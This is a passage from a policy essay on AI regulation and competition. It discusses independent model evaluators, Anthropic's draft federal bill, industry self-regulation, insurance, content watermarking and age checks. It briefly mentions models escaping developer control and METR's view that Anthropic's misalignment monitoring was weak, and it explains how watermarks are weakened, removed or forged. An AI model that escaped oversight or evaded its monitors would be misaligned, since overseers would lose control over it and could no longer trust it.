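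The amendment also includes parts of a better system. The attorney general would have to set standards for evaluators and could rate them on their record of finding real problems. If the legislature provided the money, the attorney general would also arrange public or pooled funding, so companies would no longer pay evaluators directly. To match the Gujarat reform, the state would also have to assign evaluators to companies and have someone repeat part of their work.

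Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Google and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI said that the required evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect people. It asked Massachusetts to copy Illinois, which requires a yearly audit of whether a company follows its own safety guidelines. Donnie Fowler of OpenAI compared the Illinois audit to a car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart. Google objected that no testing standards exist yet, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026).

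Google had a point, because the amendment gave the attorney general a year to develop the plan for evaluators, but evaluations were to start in January 2027. OpenAI's warning about delay is less convincing, because the amendment doesn't make a release wait for an evaluation, although the same staff might have to work on both.

The cost of the evaluations would probably do little to keep out competitors. If each one cost $2 million, which is a guess, three a year would come to 1.2 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and about 0.01 per cent for Anthropic. A shortage of evaluators could matter more. If the law covered the same five to eight companies as California's SB 53, they would need 15 to 24 evaluations a year. The largest developers could book the few experienced organisations in advance, while a company that had just crossed the revenue threshold would have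 180 days to find one.

The bill may never become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that it was still with a committee of both chambers in early December and that the House version had no AI provisions. If the chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027, the bill lapses.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

By October, Anthropic was also circulating a draft federal law that would override the Massachusetts rule it had praised. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the 37-page text never mentions Anthropic. However, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the draft was the company's. The draft sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and includes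 a revenue test.

| | Massachusetts amendment | Anthropic's draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue test | $500 million | $500 million |
| Evaluation at least every | 120 days | 180 days |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer, unless the state finds other funding | The developer |
| May payment depend on the result? | No | No |
| Who sets standards for evaluators | The attorney general | Nobody |
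| What follows a finding of danger | Publication | A report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours if the danger is imminent |

The Commerce Department could then ask a federal court to suspend the model, at first for 45 days. It would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law defines as catastrophic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

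Critics objected to nearly all of this. Evaluators would register with Commerce but certify their own competence, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Mattel, by contrast, had to satisfy a government agency that its managers couldn't influence its toy-testing laboratories. Hashim pointed out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

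Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and the states would lose much of their power to do so. Only Congress could then tighten the rules. Hashim still found the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security within companies, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied in a post that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes at length. He made four main points:

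- The draft translated some of Anthropic's ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out others that the company wanted.
- Anthropic would revise the section on state laws, because states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure a company can shut down its model.
- Blocking a model is a substantial power that needs protection against abuse, but "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".
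- The damage thresholds came from California law, and it was probably time to reconsider them.

Mowshowitz wanted the government to suspend a dangerous model first and let the company challenge the suspension quickly in court. He also thought the two halves of the draft were connected, because the evaluator a company picked would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If the evaluator was too lenient, Commerce would have little evidence to show the judge.

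Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved, since the government restricted two of its models in June without published criteria. A court would also protect a newcomer from an official who favoured its competitors. But involving a judge doesn't require limiting the judge to weighing the harm from blocking a model, or leaving evaluators without standards.

The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June, when it wanted state rules to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal (Quartz, 2026). Hashim thinks business interests won. The draft may instead have been an opening offer to members of Congress who wouldn't vote for a bill without limits on state laws. It looks like an attempt at what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, but it has not yet changed any rule.

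Anthropic's position changed again in November, when Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One principle is that companies should host evaluators with "employee-like access", as listed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Evaluators who come by invitation

Anthropic had already tried this voluntarily. In October it gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each evaluator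 works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

METR has been willing to criticise its host. In an October review, it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also wrote that examples missing from the public version, which readers therefore could not see, had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

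Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners work for the government and a bank can't remove them, but METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued consent. A law could fix this by letting a company end an evaluator's access only for a reason that a regulator accepts, such as a leak or a conflict of interest.

If officials treated hosting outside evaluators as a sign of good faith, developers without them could be at a disadvantage. Experienced evaluators may not have time for a small company and may prefer to study the most capable models. Pooled funding could reserve some of their time for newcomers.

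### A self-regulator modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. More than 3,000 firms belong to it because they must be members to do business. Their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a similar body for AI that would update its own thresholds. Thomas (2026) gives a detailed version in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, which would start from the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association that included every major frontier lab except xAI when he wrote.

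| Members would | Government would |
| --- | --- |
| Each hold a seat on the board | Set the rules for the board and approve its independent directors |
| Draft rules on testing, disclosure and spending on safety | Approve, change or reject those rules |
| Lend staff to the committees that write audit rules | Hold public consultations on major rules |
| Pay for the body through fees | Decide which companies must join |
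| Through the body, fine a company or suspend its model | Have the final say on penalties, and perhaps sue if the body fails to act |

Minor changes, such as a new test, could take effect at once, and the government would have a limited time to reverse them. Thomas thinks this would let the rules keep up with AI better than legislation can. All companies would also have to follow the same rules, so none would lose customers by being more careful than its competitors.

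This design has a clear advantage over the Massachusetts proposal, because the examiners would work for a common body and a company couldn't replace one who gave it a bad report. But the companies would still influence the body together. FINRA has enough members that it can annoy any one of them. The AI version might have only a dozen, and if fees depended on revenue, two or three would supply most of the money. Congress would have to set the fees in law so that a member couldn't bargain over them.

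Thomas argues that compliance costs would do little to entrench the leading companies because frontier models are already so expensive. This is right about paperwork, but members could write other rules that would entrench them. A long minimum testing period or a slow approval process would be hardest on newcomers. A board dominated by companies that keep their models private could restrict open-weight releases. Members could also make their own safeguards the standard, as London's weavers did.

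Thomas himself mentions a warning from finance, the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994. Dealers on the Nasdaq stock market, which FINRA's predecessor supervised, were avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more on many shares, at investors' expense. The SEC then required the predecessor to put more outsiders on its governing board. An AI body would need the same freedom from antitrust law so that competitors could agree on safety rules, but they could also use it to agree on slower or more expensive releases that mainly benefited themselves.

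The self-updating thresholds that Hassabis proposes would solve the problem of fixed compute limits going out of date, but they would also let members decide which of their competitors the rules cover. The government should therefore treat a change of threshold as a major rule and approve it before it takes effect, preferably after a vote by only the independent directors.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei, who wants to slow AI development, runs the company that is winning the race. Thomas answers that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a formal process would at least be public. This answer holds only if the government is willing to overrule the body's members.

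### Making developers pay for harm

The law can make companies pay for the damage they cause instead of telling them how to be safe. Liability is more flexible than even a performance standard, because companies choose both their level of safety and how to reach it. No company has to buy a particular technique, so a patent owner can charge no more than the technique saves in damages.

Liability deters a company less when the damages it might owe exceed its assets. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Suppose a developer worth $200 million has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose at most $200 million, so its expected loss is only $2 million. It would refuse to spend $5 million a year on a safeguard that removed the whole risk. A company worth $100 billion would face the full expected loss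 of $100 million and would buy the safeguard.

So liability tends to favour small developers, the opposite of the toy tests' effect, but it does so by leaving other people to bear the risk. Even the largest companies couldn't pay for the worst disasters they warn about. Thomas adds that courts judge a case after the harm, when it may be too late to undo it.

### What an insurer would add

Compulsory insurance could close this gap. The small developer in the example would have to pay at least $100 million a year for $10 billion of cover, unless it bought the $5 million safeguard and got a lower premium. The developer would choose and pay its insurer, just as it would an auditor, but an insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for the damage. Auditors had a similar incentive in the second year of the Gujarat trial, when their income depended on their accuracy.

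The incentive can fail. Insurance creates moral hazard, meaning a company takes less care because someone else will pay. Trout (2025) asks in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes, inspected companies and paid for research. At other times they have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

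Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI safer, but probably not without government intervention, because developers are racing for customers, safety research has high upfront costs and also helps competitors, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. He recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, but not routine accidents, through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. He would also ban "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure. Trout works for a company that insures AI. The company did not fund the paper but might benefit from a mandate.

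A single insurer has no competitor to undercut it with laxer terms, and a mutual could pay for safety research that all its members can use. But insurers may not be able to offer enough cover. Thomas notes that even together, the private nuclear insurers offer policies of only $500 million, and the government provides another layer above that. He also thinks experience with cyberattacks shows that insurers are better at stopping the worst practices, such as leaving software unpatched, than at finding the best ones.

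The mutual could also keep new developers out of the market. If developers must have insurance and only one body sells it, refusing to insure a developer has the same effect as denying it a licence. The leading AI companies would own the mutual and could easily overcharge a newcomer with no safety record. A high premium is fair if the newcomer is more dangerous, but outsiders would find that hard to judge because there is little data on AI catastrophes. Congress could require the mutual to publish how it sets premiums, accept any developer that meets its conditions, and defend a refusal or an unusually high premium before a government regulator.

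## Required AI techniques: content marking and age checks

A developer that must buy insurance can still choose its own safeguards, but some other AI rules require a particular kind of technical measure, which makes them closer to the ban on CFC inhalers. The European Union and California make AI companies mark what their systems generate so that software can recognise it, and several American states have passed laws that make app stores check users' ages.

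### Watermarks and signed records

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a statistical watermark influences which token it picks when, as often happens, more than one is reasonable. In a simple version, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" halves at each step, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but a detector with the key can count the green tokens.

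If the watermark raises the green share from half to 65 per cent, a 200-token passage will have about 130 green tokens. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages of that length would reach that number by chance. If someone rewrites half the passage, the expected number falls to 115, which about one in 50 unmarked passages would reach. The edited text would have to be four times as long to provide evidence of the watermark as strong as the original did.

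A watermark is also weaker where the model has little choice of words. According to Google's documentation, cited by i-SCOOP, detection works less well on factual answers and on text that has been heavily rewritten or translated. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that OpenAI's tests of its own text watermark also showed that editing can weaken it.

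Watermarking seems to reduce the quality of AI answers only slightly. Google DeepMind reported in Nature in 2024 that users rated watermarked and unmarked answers about equally in a trial with nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini model. According to InfoQ (2026), the watermark for Anthropic's Claude adds no delay and no extra charge.

For images, the software changes pixels in a pattern that people can't see. Google's system, SynthID, does this after a model has produced the image, so it works with any model. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's paper on the system, reports that one version survived a wider range of alterations than any earlier watermark. But Google was testing its own product. Researchers at the University of Waterloo reported in 2025 that their tool removed most SynthID marks, though Google disputed this. People can also forge a mark. The California Assembly Committee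 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) describes making a real photograph look fake by running it through an AI system that adds a watermark and changes nothing else.

A signed provenance record is a note attached to the file. It contains the name of the tool that made the content, the date, and a digital fingerprint of the content. The company signs the note with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether the content has changed since. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The record doesn't affect quality and holds far more information than a watermark, but a screenshot or an upload can remove it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as the reason for putting both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark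 on its images.

### What the EU and California require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the systems' output in a way that machines can detect. Companies that use the systems must label deepfakes, as well as text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. California's AI Transparency Act requires similar marking from providers but doesn't cover text.

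| | EU | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content that providers must mark | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
| Start | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026, postponed from January |
| Exemption for small providers | None | None since 30 September 2026 (previously up to 1 million monthly users) |
| Detection tool | Free, with some fees allowed for small providers | Free, and may belong to another company |
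| Next deadline | Watermark detectors must work together by 2 February 2027 | Large platforms and model-hosting sites from January 2027, cameras from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, or $50,000 for falsely presenting a system as an aid for disabled people, with each day counted separately |

The EU's four-month delay did not apply to the labelling of deepfakes.

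A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply with Article 50. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code generally calls for two layers of marking, in practice a signed record and a watermark. Plain text needs only one layer because it can't carry a record, and passages under 200 tokens need none. Providers must also let people check content without trying every company's detector. They can use a common interface, a readable signpost in the content, a detector that several companies share, or an equally good alternative.

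A company can comply in another way, but it must then persuade the authorities that its method is adequate. The European Commission notes that different national authorities will judge each method case by case. That gives small companies a strong reason to sign, since they would struggle to defend their own methods in several countries. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small or recent companies (European Commission, 2026). This is mildly reassuring, though the signatories include companies that only use AI, such as Lufthansa.

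California's law on frontier models exempts small companies, but in September legislators amended the AI Transparency Act to remove its exemption for systems with up to a million monthly users (SB 1000, text in CalMatters, 2026). There is little evidence that large companies sought this change to burden small ones. Nobody had registered opposition by June, and TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, supported the bill on condition of some amendments. But TechNet's requests in the committee's analysis concerned other matters, such as sales to businesses, and two civil society groups praised the wider coverage.

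TechNet did welcome another change, which removed the requirement to offer users a visible label. One of the same civil society groups objected that visible labels were the easiest way for people to tell where content came from. The bill's author worried that such labels would lead people to assume anything unlabelled was real.

The AI Act and California's law also penalize small companies differently. The AI Act caps a small company's fine at the lower of the two maximums, so a company with €2 million in turnover could be fined at most €60,000. California's daily fines could exceed that in about two weeks.

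### Who controls the techniques

Article 50 requires a result, and its code doesn't name a product. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, stresses that providers can combine techniques as long as the combination works. But IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for signed records. For those records, then, Article 50 is close to a mandate for one standard. California's law requires marks that fit "widely recognized industry standards", which probably also means C2PA.

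C2PA is a project of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open technology. Anyone can read the specification and use free software to apply it, so the problem is less serious than it would be if one company owned the standard. Members of such projects commonly promise royalty-free licences to any patents the standard needs, but the promise can't bind a patent owner who never joined.

Large companies still have the most influence. OpenAI sits on C2PA's steering committee with Adobe and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* (2026). The committee could favour its members without charging royalties, for example by making it expensive to qualify as a trusted signer. Software that checks a record must decide whose signatures to trust, so a small developer whose signature is marked "unknown" gets little benefit from the open specification.

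Google has more control over watermarks. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as SynthID partners. According to Information Age, Claude's text watermark will also be a version of SynthID. Google has released the text version as open-source software under a licence that also covers its patents on the released code, but it has not done the same for its image system. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page names partners but gives no price or licence terms, so a small company can't tell whether Google would let it use the system or what Google might charge later.

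Google's position is still weaker than Unocal's was with gasoline, because companies have other ways to comply. OpenAI has its own text watermark, textGrain, which *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports is optional for business customers who build on OpenAI's models. Meta has released free watermarking software for images and video. Google also doesn't seem to have sought the mandate. When it signed the code, it complained that more regulation could harm Europe's competitiveness and that overlapping labels would confuse people.

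The larger risk is that SynthID becomes hard to avoid because everyone checks for it. If journalists and social networks use only Google's detector, they will miss content watermarked by other companies, which will then have to join SynthID or look as though they are hiding their output. The February 2027 deadline could prevent this, as long as small companies can connect their detectors to the common system on the same terms as Google. It would also help if Google publicly promised to license the image system at a stated price.

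Public access to detectors still varies. Anyone can use Google's detector for images, video and audio. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) says that access to text detection starts with researchers, and calls the technology early and significantly limited. Caution is reasonable because a teacher might treat a weak signal as proof that a student cheated, but a watermark doesn't help the public much if few people can check it.

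### Small developers and open-weight models

A small company that builds its product on a large provider's model may get marking at no extra cost. A company that runs its own image model has to add a watermark, obtain a signing certificate and provide a detector. Most of these costs are fixed, but free software keeps them fairly low. California also lets a company send users to someone else's detector. The EU's code lets providers with fewer than a million monthly users charge unusually heavy users of an expensive detector, except journalists, researchers and regulators.

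Content marking is harder with open-weight models because the user controls the software. Anyone who downloads an image model can usually delete the step that adds the watermark. The developer can't safely include its private signing key either, since anyone could then sign content in its name. A developer can train some kinds of watermark into the model, but further training may remove them.

The EU avoids much of this difficulty by regulating systems rather than models. The code's first draft imposed firm duties on model developers who signed it, but the final version only encourages them to build in marking (Slaughter and May, 2026). A developer that releases only weights can therefore leave marking to the companies that build products from them.

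California's approach may be stricter. From January 2027, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) bars websites that offer models for download from knowingly providing a system that fails to add the required marks. A cautious website might remove small developers' models rather than examine each one. But SB 1000 softened the rules on licences. Previously, a developer that learned a user had disabled the marks had to revoke that user's licence within 96 hours, which most open-source licences don't allow. Now the developer can send a notice instead, and it has no duty to monitor users.

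None of this will stop a determined fraudster, who can use an unmarked model. The Next Web notes that the makers of many tools behind fake images have little reason to adopt marks. Marking is more useful for showing where ordinary content came from, and for catching people who make a fake with a mainstream product and don't remove the marks. The benefit is modest, but at present so is the cost. Marking could also harm people who use an AI voice because they can't speak, by revealing their disability or making their own words look fake. California has exempted such systems until 2029.

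### How age checks work

No single company owns age-checking technology, and the main methods differ in accuracy and in how much they reveal about the user.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-declaration | The user or a parent enters a birth date | Children can lie |
| Identity document | The user uploads a document, often with a selfie to match | Reveals identity, and some people have no document |
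| Face estimation | Software guesses the user's age from a selfie | Poor at telling 17 from 18 |
| Behaviour | Software guesses from what the user writes and when | Requires monitoring everyone, and makes mistakes |

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs that estimate age from faces, and even the best was wrong by about three years on average. A service that wants to keep out nearly everyone under 18 must therefore ask many people in their early twenties for further proof of age.

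Small error rates also affect many adults. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, a tenth of them under 18, and its age check misclassifies 5 per cent of each group. The chatbot will treat 50,000 minors as adults and 450,000 adults as minors. Many of those adults will then have to upload a document or accept a restricted service.

Stored identity documents can be stolen. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who attacked a contractor might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had appealed decisions about their age. A company can reduce this risk by deleting documents immediately or by accepting a digital certificate that confirms only that the holder is over 18.

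### Chatbots and app stores

American laws on chatbots mostly regulate what happens once a company knows that a user is a child. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI (O'Melveny, *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI*, 2025). The law adds protections for users the operator knows to be minors, such as reminders to take a break, but doesn't require the operator to check users' ages. This keeps compliance cheap for small companies, but rewards those that avoid finding out which users are minors. The GUARD Act, a federal bill that senators introduced in October 2025, would instead make chatbot companies verify every user's age and bar minors from AI companions.

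The app-store laws go further by requiring a store to verify each account holder's age group, get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app, and tell the app's developer which age group the user is in. Utah passed the first in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed that year. A federal judge blocked the Texas law that December on free-speech grounds, and the state appealed.

Meta has campaigned for this approach since 2023. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a group that promotes the app-store laws. Meta says the approach is more convenient for parents, who could approve apps in one place instead of proving a child's age to every app. The argument has some merit. In a 2023 study by Common Sense Media, teenagers used a median of 40 apps in a week. If each check cost 25 cents (a guess), checking one teenager separately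 for 40 apps would cost $10, and 40 companies would handle the data.

Meta would also gain. Apple and Google, which run the two main stores, would pay for most of the checks and take much of the blame for mistakes. Google's YouTube competes with Meta for teenagers' attention, while Apple competes with Meta less directly. Salop and Scheffman's model of raising rivals' costs applies only loosely, because making a store more expensive to run doesn't obviously let Meta charge more for advertising. Meta seems mainly to want someone else to bear a cost that legislators might otherwise place on it.

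Age checks by app stores could help or hurt Meta's smaller competitors. A new social network would save money if the store had already checked its users' ages. But it would also learn for certain that some of them are children, which can trigger privacy-law duties that Meta already has the staff to handle. The developer of a weather app would also have to handle age information, despite having no need for it. Apple has emphasized this last objection, and it has its own interest in avoiding the cost and liability.

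Companies that sell age checks can sell a check of the same person many times if every app must check its users. If app stores do the checking instead, Apple and Google may do it themselves and buy little from these vendors. The vendors' support for checks by individual apps therefore deserves as much suspicion as Meta's support for checks by stores.

The app store laws allow some choice of method, and no patent owner appears able to charge for every method. But the laws make developers depend on Apple and Google for information about users' ages. They also don't cover people who open Instagram or a chatbot in a web browser, so many services might need a second age check.

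California chose a cheaper method in AB 1043, which Google and Meta supported and the governor signed in October 2025. From January 2027, operating system providers must ask for the user's age or birth date when a device is set up, and pass only an age bracket to apps. The law specifies the method, but anyone can build it, and nobody has to upload a document. The method depends on parents setting up their children's devices and answering honestly. As signed, the law has no exemption for small providers, so volunteers who maintain a free operating system appear to have the same duty as Apple.
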